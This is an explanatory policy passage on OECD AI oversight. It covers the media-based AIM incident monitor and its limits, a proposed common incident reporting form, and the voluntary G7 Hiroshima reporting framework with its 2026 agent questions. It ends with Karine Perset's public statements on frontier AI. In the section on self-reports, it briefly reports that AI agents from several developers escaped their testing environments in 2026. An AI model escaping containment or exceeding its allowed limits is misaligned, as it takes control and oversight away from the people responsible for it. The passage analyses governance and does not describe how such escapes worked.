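The OECD has not always been careful about this difference. Its overview, OECD's *AI Incidents*, acknowledges that cases in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of all incidents, but the same sentence refers to "an exponential increase in AI incidents". The description of a December 2024 conference session, OECD's *AI Incidents* (2024), refers instead to a sharp increase in incidents and hazards "reported by reputable media outlets", which is as much as AIM's data can support. The OECD is similarly careful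 in the abstract of *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). The paper sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, intermittent or declining.

Editors choose which harms to cover, and their choices may differ from country to country. A celebrity deepfake is an easy story, for example, while a benefits office's wrongful rejection of claims may go unnoticed until someone sues. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines coverage in English-language articles from six countries and in American outlets of different political leanings.

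AIM has recent records from South Korea, Vietnam, Hungary and Türkiye, so it reaches well beyond the English-speaking world. But the OECD's description of its method doesn't list the languages AIM covers, and the Saudi agreement on Arabic reports shows that there were gaps. Expanding language coverage raises the incident count even if incidents haven't become more common.

In one December record, a fraudster used AI-generated photographs to ask an 81-year-old man in Taiwan for money, but bank staff and police stopped the payment. AIM's automated sorting labels this an incident, although the accompanying explanation describes the harm as "narrowly averted". Under the 2024 definitions, it is a near miss and therefore a hazard. AIM also has two records of the same fall in the price of bitcoin below $50,000. In November, it classed 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as a violation of labour rights,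 but redundancies are not in themselves illegal.

Of the first 17 records on the December page, 11 are hazards, and three of those are warnings from Bill Gates, the investor Jaan Tallinn and the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service. Seventeen records are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the broad definition of a hazard arguably covers all three warnings. But a total can't measure harm if it counts a speech and a fatal crash as one record each.

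The OECD discloses most of these limits. It does not independently verify the news reports, warns of errors and omissions, and asks people not to present AIM's contents as its official views. AIM is useful for finding cases and seeing which kinds of harm get reported, but it is a poor basis for claims about how fast harm is growing. Better figures would have to come from people who see incidents directly, including incidents the press never reports.

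### A common form for reports

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes a form that people could use to report incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal started with 88 criteria from four sources: the OECD's classification framework, its portal for product recalls, AIM, and the AI Incidents Database, which people review by hand. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29.

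Only seven of the criteria are mandatory. A reporter must give a title, a description, supporting material, information about themselves, the AI system's link to the event, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and the organisation behind it are optional. A valid report on the Australian breach could therefore omit the June date, the country and OpenAI's name. Making these details optional helps victims, who may not know which system harmed them, but it makes it harder to match reports of the same failure from two countries. National authorities can make more of the criteria mandatory.

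The three writers led the drafting, and GPAI's member countries approved the paper in December 2024. But the IDEAS catalogue lists it as the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) and names no individual authors.

Perset made the case for the framework to a wider audience in *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a post of 4 March 2025 with Rispal, Aranda and John Leo Tarver. They open with a woman who lost €830,000 to fraudsters who used deepfakes to pose as Brad Pitt. They also describe a man who spent ten days in jail after a false facial recognition match, and a healthcare system that put White patients ahead of Black patients because it used cost as a measure of need. They argue that comparable reports would help officials judge severity, find dangerous systems sooner, learn from failures abroad and align their rules.

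The healthcare case best supports Perset and her co-writers. Once people understood the cause, developers and experts reduced the bias by more than 80%, and another hospital could use that knowledge. The Brad Pitt case is weaker support, since the police already knew how such scams work and a standard form would not have stopped the payments. In the framework itself, Perset and her co-writers make a stronger argument, that agreeing on a format before countries build their reporting systems is easier than aligning those systems afterwards.

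A common format also does not by itself make anyone act on a report. The Future Society warns that reporting duties without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". The framework leaves enforcement to each country and gives no guidance on what to do after an incident.

### Take-up by late 2026

Perset continued to promote the idea publicly as a guest on the podcast *The Road to Accountable AI* in September 2025. According to the episode's summary, *Karine Perset*, the common tools that the OECD is developing include a global framework for reporting incidents, and countries without aligned safeguards risk repeating one another's mistakes. That November, GPAI's experts held a workshop on incidents in Paris, which The Future Society helped to run. The workshop contributed to the London meeting. It is unclear whether Perset spoke at either event, and the London meeting's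 rules barred attributing remarks to individuals.

The framework's clearest user is the OECD, which draws on the criteria to describe AIM's records. The OECD had planned since 2023 to let outsiders file reports through an open submission process, but this was still in development in December 2026. Perset and her co-writers had encouraged national authorities to test the framework, but neither the OECD's overview of its incident work nor its account of AIM's method names a country or regulator that has adopted it.

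India and Australia could both do so. India has announced a national database of AI incidents, and Australia's planned regulator will require companies to report incidents quickly. If the two governments design their own forms first, they will create the mismatch that the framework was meant to prevent.

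## What developers of advanced AI report about their risks

Incident reports describe harm that has already happened, but governments also want to know what developers do to prevent it. At the request of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, the OECD therefore opened a public questionnaire for developers in February 2025, called the Hiroshima reporting framework. Perset co-wrote the first analysis of the answers.

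### The code and the questionnaire

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, to deal with the risks of advanced AI. According to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, its framework consists of an OECD report on generative AI, a set of guiding principles, joint projects and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is voluntary and lists 11 actions:

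1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's development and use.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
4. Share information and report incidents across the industry and to governments and others.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
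6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Develop ways to authenticate content and trace its origin, such as watermarks.
8. Prioritise research on reducing risks to society, safety and security.
9. Prioritise AI that addresses global problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards.
11. Control the data that go into a system, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

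These actions are broad enough that a company that tests a model for an afternoon and one that tests it for three months could both say they take the first one.

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor how organisations were applying the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with advice from businesses, academics and civil society, and tested it between 9 July and 6 September with 20 organisations in 10 countries. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), these organisations ranged from developers of advanced AI to start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. Half of the countries were outside the G7. No organisations from France or Italy took part, although Italy held the G7 presidency that year. The OECD then set out to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes and build an online form.

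The first version had 39 questions under seven headings: identifying risks, managing them, transparency, governance and incidents, content authentication, safety research, and human and global interests. Developers, deployers and providers of advanced AI can submit reports, which the OECD publishes on OECD.AI. Nobody certifies the answers, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes no process for checking them.

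### What 20 organisations reported

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that committed to take part when the framework was launched. Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (September 2025) analyses what 20 organisations from different sectors and countries wrote in their submissions. It goes through the submissions theme by theme and calls the results "preliminary insights".

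OECD publications give different totals for this first round. The OECD announced 19 reports in April 2025 in *A milestone in international AI transparency* and had published 25 by the end of the year. *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses 20, according to its abstract, but the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now describes it as an analysis of all 25. One report probably arrived between April and the analysis, and five more came too late to be included.

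Some respondents assessed risks to society as a whole, while others assessed only what could go wrong in a single application. They generally classified risks in line with frameworks such as the OECD AI Principles and the EU's AI Act, and combined measurements with expert judgement. According to the paper's summary on OECD.AI, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, many also used AI tools and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

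Developers of highly capable models reported using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For instance, a company might decide in advance not to release a model that can give real help with making a biological weapon until it has added stronger protections.

Respondents described several layers of protection. They filtered training data, adjusted models after training, moderated outputs, tested systems in secure environments and released them in stages. A few were exploring security concerns about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks.

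Organisations reported governance measures that included dedicated teams, specialist committees, board oversight and incident response plans. Most also told users when AI was involved, through their policies or product design. Far fewer had technical means of marking content, such as watermarks and cryptographic signatures, and those that did were mainly large firms running pilots.

Larger technology firms focused on systemic risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them, while smaller developers focused on specific risks and gave information directly to clients in contracts, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). The difference may reflect what the firms sell more than how careful they are. A ten-person company that adapts someone else's model to search legal documents has little reason to study that model's effect on elections.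 But the public can't read the company's contracts, so a questionnaire may be the only way for outsiders to learn how it handles risk.

### What self-reports can show

If a company writes that it red-teams every model before release, readers can hold it to that public statement, but they don't learn how long the testers had, what they found, or whether the company has ever delayed a release because of the testing. The paper records what companies say they do, and its evidence can't show whether those practices reduce harm.

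Participation was also voluntary. A developer with a weak safety programme could decline to take part, so "most organisations" in the findings means most of 20 volunteers. The findings don't show change over time either, because there was no earlier round of reports to compare them with. The OECD's summary describes investment in safety research as growing, but at best this reflects what respondents said about their own investment.

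The OECD's press release opens by stating that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The paper shows only that 20 organisations say they are taking such steps.

In 2026, AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaped their testing environments, according to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 post on OECD.AI by Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had submitted reports in 2025, and the respondents as a group had described secure testing environments among their practices. The escapes don't prove that any report was false, because a company can have a secure environment and still configure it badly. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé add that a system's behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict its behaviour in use, which limits what even an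 honest and detailed answer about testing can show.

Perset's 2011 report on internet intermediaries sets out conditions for effective self-regulation that are useful for judging the Hiroshima framework, though she has not applied them to it herself. AI developers share an interest in public trust, but each also gains by releasing products before its rivals. The code's objectives are too broad to count as clear. Citizens can read the reports, although the respondents had less developed contacts with civil society than with governments and academics. The code has no penalty for developers that ignore it or leave a question blank, so it clearly fails the condition that rules be enforceable.

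In *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Elise Fischer and Jenna Presta object that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. Respondents to the Hiroshima framework also decide how much to disclose, so the objection applies there too, although Fischer and Presta were not writing about it.

### The case for voluntary reporting

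The main argument for the framework is that a common format makes companies easier to compare. Business at OECD (2025), which represents employers at the organisation, called the framework a "promising potential tool" for coherent governance and expected it to help spread good practices. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD director for science and technology, argued that voluntary reporting provides common reference points, reduces regulatory fragmentation and helps smaller firms adopt AI.

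Several participants also found that preparing a report clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a guide to the Hiroshima process, describes a transparency report as both insurance against problems and a management tool. In a case study in the handbook, Muneki Nemoto of the Japanese telecoms company NTT says companies should collaborate on risk management rather than compete.

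Most of these supporters have a stake in the framework because they run it, take part in it or represent participants. But the internal benefit is plausible for the firms a regulator would worry about, those where no one has yet written down who can stop a release. A public answer also gives journalists, customers and officials a dated statement to compare with later events, as the escapes of 2026 illustrate.

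The participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and deter others from joining. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that writes vaguely about "robust processes". But if nobody may say that one report describes better practice than another, careful developers gain little from reporting in detail. Independent checks would ease the problem by removing the advantage of vague answers, but they would also cost money and make the scheme less attractive to volunteers.

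Voluntary reporting can also work alongside binding law. In *Bridging frameworks*, a September 2026 post, Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter describe how the French safety centre CeSIA compared the updated questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions relate to EU requirements and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly. A company that has gathered evidence for the EU can therefore reuse much of it. According to Ségerie and Salter, the Hiroshima framework adds publicity, because anyone can read the reports.

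### Version 2.0 and AI agents

The OECD launched the updated questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Participants in the first round had asked for clearer guidance, simpler forms and questions suited to their roles. Version 2.0 therefore separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that a hospital using a purchased system does not have to explain how it was trained. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they carry it out. The questionnaire also covers AI agents, which barely featured in the original design.

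The update is meant to attract small and medium-sized firms, and OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report. They included OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, which had reported in 2025, was not on the list, though it could still submit a report without a pledge. Business at OECD had described the original framework as aimed specifically at developers of the most advanced systems. Reports from ordinary users of AI add little to what governments know about the few companies building them.

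By the end of September the OECD had received 31 reports under the new version, fewer than the number of pledges. Perset's colleagues Sara Rendtorff-Smith, Eunseo Dana Choi and Lucia Russo described this group in a 23 November post, *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

Russo and Choi then looked at the answers about agents in *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December:

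| Organisations | Number |
|---|---|
| Submitted a report under version 2.0 | 31 |
| Build or deploy AI agents | 26 |
| Report specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 |
| Describe how their risk management covers agents over a system's lifecycle | 16 |
| Assess the agent's tools, data, memory and connections as well as the model | 8 |

The last row is the most informative. A model that only writes text can do limited damage, but the same model with a web browser and a set of passwords can enter other people's systems. An assessment of the model alone could miss that danger, and only 8 of the 26 organisations described looking beyond the model. One of the eight, a micro-enterprise, checks which connectors and tools each AI product can reach and what it could do without a human. Some of the other 18 may also look beyond the model but not have mentioned it. The figures still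 show a gap that officials could ask about, which was harder to see in the first version's free-text answers.

### Common algorithms and shared risks

On 11 September 2025, two weeks before her paper appeared, the podcast host Kevin Werbach released an interview with Perset, then the division's acting head. The episode summary, *Karine Perset*, paraphrases her rather than quoting her. It traces the OECD's AI work to a 2016 foresight forum and mentions more than 250 indicators of countries' development in investment, research, infrastructure and skills.

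Its central argument is that AI systems are spreading through every sector and rely on common algorithms, which create shared risks. For example, if hospitals in Portugal and Canada buy triage software built on the same model, both may inherit a flaw that makes the software underestimate chest pain in women. If Portugal found the flaw first and told nobody, Canadian patients would suffer from it too. The summary therefore warns that countries without aligned safeguards may repeat one another's mistakes. It adds that countries that coordinate and share data responsibly can strengthen their economies and public trust.

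This is a good argument for sharing information, and it explains the interest in common formats for incident reports and developers' reports. It is a weaker argument for identical safeguards. If every country relies on the same test and it misses the flaw in the triage software, they will all miss it, but a country with a different test might catch it. Perset's 2020 position, that governments should agree on principles and try out different policies, allows for such differences. The summary does not say how she would balance them against common approaches.

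### Perset on frontier AI

Perset has said little in her own name about the most capable systems. Her clearest statement is in *Karine Perset*, *TIME* magazine's profile of August 2026. She told the magazine that accountability covers whether a system respects the other OECD AI Principles as well as whether it works. "The more capable and autonomous these systems become, the more rests on that," she added. The journalist, not Perset, wrote of the industry's duty to minimise "its risks to humanity". She links greater capability to greater responsibility but does not name a catastrophe or estimate its likelihood.

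Perset has often been present when others discussed such risks. In October 2022 she and Duncan Cass-Beggs, who headed the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, opened a closed workshop with experts from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and several research centres. They outlined the OECD's relevant projects, with his unit studying emerging global existential risks and hers working on risk assessment and incident monitoring. According to the OECD's summary (OECD, 2023), the experts agreed that future AI could produce critical and potentially existential risks that deserve governments' attention. The organisers had mainly invited people who worked on long-term risks, so the agreement is weak evidence of expert opinion in general, and it is not evidence of Perset's own opinion.

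A larger group, the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, first met in July 2023 with 54 members. The experts disagreed there over whether AGI was possible, whether it might bring existential risks, and how much attention to give such questions compared with present harms. Perset opened that meeting with an overview of the OECD's role. She gave brief opening remarks on the meeting's context at a later session, and in November 2024 she welcomed the group and told it about the merger with GPAI (OECD, 2025). The group met under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, so her silence in the summaries is weak evidence about her views.

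Perset's most direct public involvement with frontier AI came on 7 February 2025, the day the Hiroshima framework opened. *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (OECD, 2025) reports that she presented an OECD survey on thresholds for advanced AI at a session in Palaiseau, near Paris, that the OECD ran with the UK AI Safety Institute. The survey had 166 expert respondents, and another 45 people answered a public consultation. Preliminary results, which others had presented to the futures group in November, showed agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone and that outsiders should be able to verify them. The Hiroshima framework does not provide for outside verification of the capability thresholds in its reports.

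Other participants in Palaiseau compared AI with aviation, where American regulators accept at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. They doubted that anyone could set such a figure for frontier AI, which changes quickly and has little accident history. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began discussing thresholds. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports these as participants' views, and none can be attributed to Perset.

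She is also listed as a contributor to the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025, but her page there, *Karine Perset*, is a biography. That page, the OECD's written summaries and the *TIME* profile contain no direct statement by her on loss of control or catastrophic risk. The public record of these events doesn't show whether she thinks such outcomes are likely or whether she would support stricter rules to prevent them.
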